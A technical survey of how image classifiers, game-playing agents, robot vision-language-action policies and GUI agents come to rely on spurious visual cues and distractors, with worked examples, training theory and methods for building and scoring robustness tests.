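# Robustness of image classifiers and vision-based agents to visual distractors and spurious features

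## What a spurious visual cue is

A spurious visual cue is a property of an image that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data but does not determine it. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so an animal classifier can identify nearly all the cows in its training data by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Programs that play video games, move robot arms or operate software from screenshots can also come to depend on such cues. In this report, robustness means that a model keeps giving right answers when such a cue changes or when irrelevant content appears in the image.

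An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. A policy is a function that maps an agent's observations to actions, such as a game frame to a button press or a camera image to a gripper movement. Developers train both kinds of model on many examples. They measure how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers (or, for some policies, how much reward its actions earn) and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the result. They then test the model on held-out examples, which usually come from the same collection.

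Visuals are fixed when part of the model's input never varies across the training examples, or varies only in step with the right answer. A wildlife camera, for example, stands in one place and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes between pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten such locations in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures taken at the same locations on other days, and in 41% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since each site also has its own camera type and viewing angle, though a rectangular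 crop still includes some background.

### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer or action. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang et al., 2023) gives the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the shape of the beak and wings is core and the lake or forest behind the bird is spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) draws much the same distinction, defining core attributes as those that are always part of the object, as limbs are for a dog, and spurious ones as those that only tend to appear alongside it.

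Such a correlation can come from the world or from the way people collected the data, a distinction that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes explicit. For example, waterbirds spend their time near water, but a signature that appears only on pictures of one class is an accident of the dataset. The survey also distinguishes the correlation from a shortcut, which is a rule the model learns that works in training because it uses a spurious cue. A model may ignore a spurious cue in its dataset, so finding the cue does not show that the model depends on it.

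Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. An observation x arises from task-relevant factors u and task-irrelevant factors v, and the right output y depends only on u, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A model π has learned a shortcut when its output also depends on v, so that π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u). This can happen whenever u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v).

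*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many problems researchers already knew separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, are symptoms of the same underlying problem. The paper classifies decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both the training data and new examples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still work.

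Their toy demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. The training pictures couldn't rule this out, since shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes (the moons were smaller). When several rules work, the one a network learns depends partly on which is easiest to learn. Roboticists now define the problem in nearly the same way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines shortcut learning as a policy exploiting a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and consequently failing when conditions shift.

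### An example with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of each show the animal on its usual background. A rule could ignore the animal and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

| Animal | Background | Photographs | Right answers from the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 475 | 475 |
| Cow | Sand | 25 | 0 |
| Camel | Sand | 475 | 475 |
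| Camel | Grass | 25 | 0 |

The rule gets 950 of 1,000 photographs right, an average accuracy of 95%, but it gets all 50 unusual pairings wrong. Testing it on new photographs from the same source would give about 95% again and would not expose this failure. A rule that goes by the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on every row of the table has an average five points lower, so a developer who chose by average accuracy would keep the background rule.

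Worst-group accuracy corrects for this by measuring accuracy on the combination of class and spurious cue where the model does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the measure to Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographed birds on land or water scenes. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Real models rarely rely on the background alone, and the 60% suggests that this one used both the bird and the scene.

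That network had been pretrained, meaning it was first trained on a large general image collection. When Joshi and colleagues used ordinary training on Waterbirds without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was only about 10% to 24%, depending on the settings, while average accuracy was between 82% and 89%.

The measure requires someone to suspect the cue in advance and label the images by it. It is also noisy for rare groups. With 25 photographs of cows on sand, each photograph changes the estimate by four percentage points. Tests that alter an image and compare the two outcomes avoid the problem of small groups. They use other scores, such as the net drop in success and the flip rate.

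### Removing a cue, reversing it, and adding something else

People use "changing the background" to mean three different alterations, and the same model can score very differently on them.

In the first, the tester removes the cue, for instance by cutting out each cow and camel and placing it on plain grey. The background rule then scores about 50%, the same as chance. Random backgrounds have the same effect on average because they are unrelated to the label. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares accuracy on random backgrounds with accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class. Both sets contain composite images, so editing artifacts cannot explain the difference.

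Removing the background usually lowers accuracy, even for good models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed objects on black, white and noise backgrounds and found accuracy about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with a consistent pattern across 35 models. When they instead deleted the object and kept the background, six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

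Reversing the cue makes it point to the wrong answer, for example by putting every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The background rule then scores 0%, far below chance. Unlike removal, reversal supplies false evidence, so if a model does much worse under reversal than under removal, the background can mislead it. The benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) tests classifiers in this way.

Xing and colleagues report a clear case of a spurious visual cue in a robot. They fine-tuned a policy called π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot was given instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and carried out C.

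The third alteration leaves the cue unchanged and adds irrelevant content, such as a parked jeep in the corner of every photograph. The jeep is a distractor, meaning visible content that is irrelevant to the task, whether or not it was present in training. If the tester draws the new content on top of the image or screen, as with a pop-up window, it is also an overlay. The background rule still scores 95% because the grass and sand haven't changed, so a model that ignores the animal can score well on a test with added objects. Conversely, a model that relies on shape may lose accuracy when the jeep hides a leg, but that drop is not evidence of a shortcut.

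Distractors and spurious cues overlap when irrelevant content happens to correlate with the right answer. But spurious correlations can also involve only relevant content. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), a study of driving and manipulation tasks, has a separate category for correlations between two parts of the scene that both matter. Suppose that in training the car ahead always brakes when the light turns red. Both the traffic light and the car's brake lights matter to a driver, but a policy that relies only on the brake lights will run a red light when the road is empty.

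### Four kinds of system

Image classifiers have the longest record of such tests. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with one label per picture. Researchers run similar tests on vision-language models, which link images to text and can also name what a picture shows.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. No one labels the correct action; instead, training shifts the agent's policy towards whatever raised its score. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied heavily on the on-screen scoreboard and timer, which change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target.

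Robot policies turn camera images into movements. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires a VLA to generate the control commands itself, which excludes systems that only choose from ready-made skills. Some designs also take readings of the robot's own state, as the general formula in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) allows.

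GUI agents operate software through its graphical interface, taking in screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Computer Use as a deployed example that can edit documents and move files across a whole desktop. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that command-line agents get text back, often with a code that marks success or failure. A GUI agent has to work out from pixels whether its last click had any effect. It also has to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to, which is called grounding.

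### When the background is evidence

People also use surroundings to work out what a half-hidden object is, according to *Context in object detection* (2025). In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to dismissing every regular pairing of object and background as spurious. In one of their pictures, the dog is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in view. In another, a cheetah stands in fresh snow in South Africa, and the background wrongly suggests a snow leopard. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier that used only backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had misclassified.

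Whether context helps can also depend on the model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 71% of objects in isolation but 62% in their full scenes, while the background helped another model, InternVL.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the conditions in which people will use the model. In the 1,000 photographs, an animal on grass is a cow with 95% probability. For a survey of farms that resemble the photographs, grass is sound evidence, and it is valuable when the animal is far away. Grass is misleading at a zoo that keeps its camels on a lawn. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and as unstable otherwise. In its example of coloured digits, shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every environment.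 Colour is more informative in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. A model that ignores colour is safe across environments but loses accuracy in any environment where it could have learned how colour relates to the label there.

Xing and colleagues make a similar judgement in their formal definition, because they assume that the irrelevant factors are independent of the right answer outside the training set. This is reasonable for a camera's viewpoint, but whether it holds for cows and grass depends on where the model will be used.

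Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 research papers justify calling a correlation spurious. In statistics the term means a non-causal correlation, but only 12 of the papers relied on a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Papers also cited relevance to the task (36%), possible harm (28%) and what a human would use (18%), and some gave more than one reason.

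A visual cue that is irrelevant to the task can still predict the correct label under some conditions. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect a metal token which radiology staff place in the corner of an X-ray. The token identified the hospital, and since pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others, it predicted the diagnosis at the hospitals in the training data. The classifier did badly at other hospitals. No doctor would call the token relevant, but the failure to generalise appeared only when the scans came from somewhere new. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who ask for generalisation rarely specify the conditions they mean, even though no correlation holds under all conditions.

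## Why training on fixed visuals produces shortcuts

Training a classifier to tell cows from camels often produces a rule that depends on the scenery, even when shape alone would be enough to classify every image correctly. A model with only two inputs can show why.

### Two inputs that always agree

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. For each photograph, the model receives a core feature with value a·y and a cue with value B·y. The constants a and B set how strongly each appears in the input, so a large B could represent a background that fills most of the picture.

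Logistic regression multiplies the inputs by two weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results to get a score s. It predicts "cow" if s is positive and "camel" if s is negative. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), is large when s has the wrong sign and near zero when s has the right sign and is far from zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. For a single example, that direction is y times the inputs, multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(y·s)).

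Since y·y = 1, y times the inputs is (a, B) for cows and camels alike. Every example therefore pushes the weights in the same direction, and weights that start at zero keep the ratio a to B however long training lasts. With a = 1 and B = 3, the scores for the right answer are proportional to these numbers:

| Test photograph | From the core feature | From the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 9 | 10 |
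| Cue removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue reversed | 1 | −9 | −8 |

The model classifies every training photograph correctly but fails whenever the cue is reversed. It makes no errors when the cue is absent, but its score is only a tenth of its score on the training photographs, and noise in real images could easily outweigh a score that small.

The weights (1, 0), which ignore the cue, would also classify the training set perfectly. Gradient descent does not reach them because the two inputs differ only in size, and the same change in weight lowers the loss more when applied to the larger input, the cue. Training also slows as the scores improve, because the factor 1/(1 + e^(y·s)) falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.007 once y·s reaches 5. By the time the cue has brought the loss close to zero, the gradient is too small to strengthen the core feature much.

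### When 5% of the photographs contradict the cue

Suppose 5% of the training photographs have a reversed cue, like the cows on sand and camels on grass earlier. These photographs push the weights along (a, −B). At the start all examples push equally hard, so the average push is proportional to (1, 0.95·3 − 0.05·3) = (1, 2.7). After one step, the score for the right answer is proportional to 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 on the usual photographs and 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 on the exceptions.

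The balance then shifts because the usual photographs soon have good scores and affect the weights only slightly, while the few exceptions still have bad scores and affect them strongly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this case using the exponential loss e^(−y·s), which leads to similar long-run behaviour. They proved that the cue's weight never exceeds ln(p/(1−p))/(2B), where p is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. Here that limit is about 0.49. The core feature's weight has no limit because every example increases it. Once it passes 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, the model classifies the exceptions correctly too.

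The cue's share of the score then shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues also solved the case a = B = 1 exactly. For p = 0.95 their formulas give the following weights, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

| Training time | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
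| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Variety in the data therefore affects both the start of training and the solution it would reach if it continued indefinitely. Without exceptions to the cue, the weights would keep their original ratio forever, and even a small share of exceptions changes that final solution. The early effect depends on how large the share is. The first update to the cue's weight is proportional to (2p − 1)·B, where p is the fraction of examples in which the cue is right, so the update is zero only when the cue is right half the time. With a = 1 and B = 3, the model gets the exceptions right after the first step only if they make up more than 44% of the data.

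To look for the slow effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that opposed it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new images and doesn't move the ideal boundary between the classes, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

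With real images, a classifier may keep relying on the spurious cue however long it trains. Some animals are hard to recognise by shape, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear rule needs larger weights to separate more images. A rule that uses the cue for most images and the core feature for the few exceptions can work with smaller weights, and long training on separable data tends towards the rule with the smallest weights.

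A fixed visual can reduce accuracy even if it doesn't predict the image's class. In another experiment, the same team drew a line on every CIFAR-10 picture, regardless of class, then made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. They attribute the drop to the network having learned to use the pixels under the line, which also carried information about the object, so brightening the line changed the network's output.

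### Availability and predictivity

In the two-input model, p describes how often the cue is right and B how strongly it appears. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the first property predictivity and the second availability. Predictivity is the probability that a feature on its own indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. Availability depends on the feature's size, how often it repeats, and how many nonlinear steps a model needs to recover it.

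The researchers generated artificial data in which they could separately set how often each feature was right and how available it was. Because some use of a correlated cue can be optimal, they compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut feature's amplitude was 64 times that of the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias was greater in networks with more layers.

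Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the derivation above. This is probably because the two features in these data are noisy and often disagree, so a linear model can learn to offset a large input with a small weight. In the first two-input example, the features never disagree, and in the second, the model takes very long to learn this correction.

Hermann and colleagues used several approximations to derive a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ rises with its predictivity. For example, μ is 1.28 for a feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that does so 85% of the time. Under this rule, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature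 once that feature's amplitude is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

The same preference appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. They then varied how well the background predicted the label in Waterbirds while keeping the bird 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, deleting patches of it or removing its colour raised that accuracy. These changes made the background harder to use without altering how often it matched the label, which is good evidence that availability matters separately from predictiveness.

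However, the two properties are partly linked in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a cue rose as its correlation with the label rose.

### Simplicity bias

A classifier can also rely on a spurious feature instead of a core one because the core feature requires a more complicated rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature. A single threshold is enough if one class has low values and the other has high values, but the rule needs several if the classes alternate in bands along the scale.

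In one well-known experiment, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit zero with cars, and the other paired the digit one with trucks. Four standard network designs reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits. Shuffling the photographs between classes did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

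Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the label better. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data that combined one simple feature, which predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, with many banded features that each predicted it correctly every time. The networks ignored the banded features and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same size trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. The simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the same source, where a shortcut normally does no harm.

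These are extreme results from datasets built to produce a clear contrast. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their definition covers networks with one hidden layer. In ordinary photographs the preference is usually partial, as with the Waterbirds network, which apparently used both the bird and the scene.

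### Scenery and score displays in games

A policy can pick up spurious cues from the way a task unfolds. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so its position is a cue to the ball's position. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the agent earns reward by moving right, which makes the clouds and background textures slide left. Their position, like the timer, indicates how far the agent has come. Song and colleagues found that the *Sonic* agent's policy was sensitive to these background objects and to the scoreboard. They call this observational overfitting, in which an agent overfits to properties of its observations that have no bearing on how the environment works.

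To measure the scoreboard's effect, the researchers covered it with a black rectangle while training agents on 47 levels, then tested them on 11 others. Average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Both agents had trained until they earned a reward of 5,000, so the scoreboard was probably only a small part of the problem.

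Song and colleagues' formal model explains why an agent can do well in its training levels while relying on the scenery. The environment has an underlying state s, such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The agent sees a combination of f(s), which has the same form in every level, and g(s), the scenery, which changes from level to level. Both are computed from s, so within one level g can be as informative as f. In a linear version with a single training level, a policy can take any fraction of its action from f and the rest from g without changing what it does in that level. For a one-step version of this problem, they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights leaves some dependence on g, so the policy does worse in new levels.

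In longer linear control tasks, the performance gap between training levels and new ones grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery inputs. Adding layers narrowed the gap, while Hermann and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their shortcut was easier to extract than the core feature, whereas the core and scenery inputs in these tasks were similar random projections of the state, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the kind of cue.

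### Robot data collected in separate places

Robot policies often learn from demonstrations that many laboratories recorded separately. Xing and colleagues examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection with more than a million recorded episodes. Each part typically shows a few scenes and a short list of tasks. The researchers compared the first frames of the episodes and found much less visual variety within each part than in general image collections. They also found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one part.

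With data like these, the look of a room can reveal the task. In simulation, three policies trained on the collection received the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", but all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

In the formal argument, the training set is an equal mixture of two sub-datasets, and within each one the relevant factors u (such as the instruction) are independent of the irrelevant factors v (such as the viewpoint). The strength of the spurious correlation is the normalised mutual information, 2·I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)), which ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I(u, v) is the number of bits of information that one factor provides about the other. If the sub-datasets share no viewpoints or instructions, the correlation strength equals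 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets.

If each laboratory uses one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions per laboratory, C is 8 and the correlation falls to 0.33. With sixteen of each, the correlation is 0.2. But I(u, v) is one bit in all three cases, because any viewpoint still reveals which laboratory the episode came from. More variety within each laboratory makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to learn, but doesn't remove it.

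Overlap between the laboratories' sub-datasets can remove the correlation between viewpoint and instruction. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on this correlation that falls to zero when every viewpoint and every instruction occurs in both sub-datasets. But the bound as stated also needs the shared values to be equally common in both. For example, suppose one set of photographs has 95% cows and, independently, 95% grass backgrounds, and a second set of the same size has 5% of each. Both animals and both backgrounds occur in both sets, so the bound is zero. Yet in the combined data, the normalised mutual information between animal and background is about 0.55, and predicting the animal from the background is right 90.5% of the time.

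The distance between sub-datasets also matters, for the same reason B mattered in the two-input model. In a linear policy that starts from zero weights, the first update to each factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the correct action. Moving the two viewpoints further apart makes the first update to the viewpoint's weight larger. The sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, and Xing and colleagues give this as the reason policies respond to the scene and neglect the instructions.

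They tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated environment in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. Each of two sets of demonstrations had its own range of viewpoints and its own bowl positions, and the tests swapped the pairings. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut use in all three policies they tried. The policies typically stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the right task, so a policy can rely less on the shortcut even while its success rate is still zero.

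More visual variety made performance worse when it was correlated with the task. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate fell to zero on tasks shown from other tasks' viewpoints.

The researchers also tried two ways of removing π0's viewpoint shortcut on a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations for each of the two original pairings. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, and 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous.

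| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two original pairings | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object improved performance substantially, though the exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials. The demonstrations with this object only gave the policy one task in which the viewpoint did not predict the right action. They did not show either of the original tasks from the missing viewpoint.

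Later work has reproduced the viewpoint shortcut. A baseline policy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) never completed the instructed task when the views were swapped, and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The training data alone do not determine whether a model learns the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, and SmolVLA, a small model, showed no shortcut behaviour. When the researchers replaced its pretrained vision-language component with PaliGemma, the one π0 uses, it became the most prone to the shortcut of the SmolVLA variants tested. A variant built on the component with the best general benchmark scores also followed the viewpoint often. In the three models whose layers the researchers examined, the viewpoint pulled the planned action towards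 the wrong task in the early layers. SmolVLA largely corrected this in later layers by using the instruction, while in the models prone to the shortcut the correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

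## How distractor and overlay tests are built and scored

Most tests for spurious cues and distractors are paired. The tester runs the same model on the same item with and without one visual change, then compares the outcomes. The change should not alter the correct answer. The target should stay visible, unless the test is about hiding it, and the agent should still be able to complete the task.

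### Kinds of alteration

| Alteration | What it can reveal | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | Reliance on colour | Any colour that the instruction mentions |
| Swapping the background | Reliance on scenery | The object's size, position and outline |
| Animating the background | Sensitivity to irrelevant motion | Visibility of everything the agent has to control |
| Adding objects | Confusion between the target and other things | A single correct target and a clear path to it |
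| Masking the target | Use of other information in its place | Everything outside the mask |
| Blending in or pasting an overlay | Sensitivity to faded or covered content | Visibility of the target, or a way to remove the overlay |
| Changing zoom or style | Reliance on screen position, size or appearance | The target element and the words that identify it |

Testers can control appearance most precisely in simulation. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physics tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) built a version that varies the figure's colour, the floor, the background, the lighting and the camera without changing the physics. One random seed sets the appearance and another sets the starting position, so testers can repeat the same start with a different appearance. They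 can also switch on one kind of change at a time. To choose limits for the camera and lighting, Grigsby and Qi generated many versions and checked that none hid information the task needs.

Swapping the background of a photograph is harder because someone has to cut the object out, and the hole left behind can give a network a clue to the object's class. In *Noise or Signal*, networks trained only on cut-out objects got about 23% right on pictures with the object removed, where guessing gives 11%. They had probably learned to use the size of the removed box. The researchers filled some holes with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. They avoided software that guesses the missing content because it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues used such software, but a person supervised each fill and discarded the bad ones. They also checked whether 18 properties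 of their composites, such as object size and distance from the edge, varied with how unrelated the object and background were. The largest correlation was 0.027, too small for any of these properties to explain much of the fall in accuracy they measured.

*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) creates moving backgrounds by playing videos behind the simulated figure. In one experiment, it blends the video with the original background at an adjustable weight, so the tester can increase the distraction gradually. It can also hold the camera still for a whole episode or let it drift at every step. *StarWM* (2026) uses a related benchmark with an easy setting that keeps the ground visible and a hard setting in which the video covers the ground too. A lower score on the hard setting may come from the missing ground as well as the extra video.

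Adding objects to a robot's workspace raises a similar problem if the target moves at the same time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) groups both changes under "layout" but also scores them separately, because a policy may be unaffected by clutter but still depend on the target being in its usual place.

Overlays can change which action is right. If a pop-up covers a "Submit" button, the agent should first click the pop-up's close button, but a test that accepts only a click on "Submit" would mark that as wrong. Scoring the final outcome avoids this problem, provided the agent can dismiss the pop-up. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people try a sample of the altered tasks before testing any agents, and they completed every task within the ten steps that the agents would get.

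Zoom changes where the target is, so the tester has to update the stored answer. For *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each web page, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text and one in a new style, and used software to locate the target again in each. People then reviewed every item and kept it only if all four versions, including the original, looked believable and had a correctly placed target box and an unambiguous instruction. These checks don't make the versions equally hard. At 70% zoom, a button moves and also shrinks to 49% of its original area. The restyled pages also have their buttons in a new order, so a drop in accuracy on them could come from the new style or the new order.

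### What a drop in success can mean

Suppose a classifier recognises a cow in a field but fails when someone pastes the same cow onto sand. It may have relied on the grass, or it may handle any unfamiliar image badly, including one with rough edges around the animal. The cow may also be harder to see, because brown stands out less against sand than against grass.

Matched controls help to separate these explanations. The following invented results are for a classifier of cows and camels:

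| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% |
| Pasted onto a background from another photograph of the same animal | 86% |
| Pasted onto a street, which goes with neither animal | 78% |
| Pasted onto the other animal's usual background | 58% |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 86% even though the background still indicates the right animal, so this drop reflects the editing or a weakness on composite images. Replacing the helpful background with a neutral one lowers accuracy by another 8 points, and reversing the cue lowers it by 20 more. A tester who compared only the originals with the reversed images would attribute 37 points to the background instead of 28. *Noise or Signal* also includes a reversed condition, which places each object on a background from the next of its nine classes.

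Controlling for editing does not make every object equally easy to see on every background. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish a background that is unrelated to the object from one that is a poor visual match for it.

A model's wrong answers can also show whether it relies on a particular cue, because reliance sends the errors to the class associated with that cue, while general weakness on altered images would tend to spread them over several classes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models on data in which a cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, appeared with only one class. They then added the tag to untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the tag's class, a proportion they call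 the spurious score. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Tests with moving backgrounds need a control for motion. *StarWM* plays a video in order in one condition and shows random frames from it in another. Both conditions use the same video, so a difference in score must come from the order of the frames. However, shuffled frames are less predictable and also change more from one moment to the next, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

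To rule out added difficulty as the cause of a lower score, testers can make the altered task easier than the original. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent's job is no harder, but the paddle no longer indicates the height of the ball. About 130 people also practised one game each, played it for 15 minutes and then played an altered version for another 15. Average human scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games.

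This is good evidence that most of the altered games were not harder for people. The size of the rise is less certain, because everyone played the altered version last, after more practice. An easier game can still look unfamiliar to an agent, so a drop in the agent's performance does not by itself prove that it relied on a particular cue. The inference is strongest in cases like Pong, where each frame still looks like the ordinary game and only the suspected cue is missing.

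### When success is a bad sign

When a test masks the target object, a high score is a bad sign. A classifier that still answers "cow" with the cow removed must be using something else in the picture.

Fei and colleagues gave the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to go for the original object. The policy was largely ignoring the instruction, so its steady performance when they reworded instructions didn't show that it understood language well.

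A high score after masking is suspicious only if the mask removes every legitimate source of the information. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, the policies almost always failed. When they blacked out only the camera viewing the scene from outside, three policies still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time, but these policies also had a camera on the robot's wrist that showed the objects at close range.

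### Why saliency maps do not settle the matter

A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each region affects a model's output. It might suggest whether a model uses the cow or the grass without tests on altered images.

A saliency map shows where a model looks but not which property it uses there. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for pointy noses with one for big noses. Both maps highlight the nose and look nearly the same, although the classifiers respond to different features. Similarly, earlier work that changed the opponent's behaviour in Pong showed that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues note that maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests instead that the agents track everything relevant.

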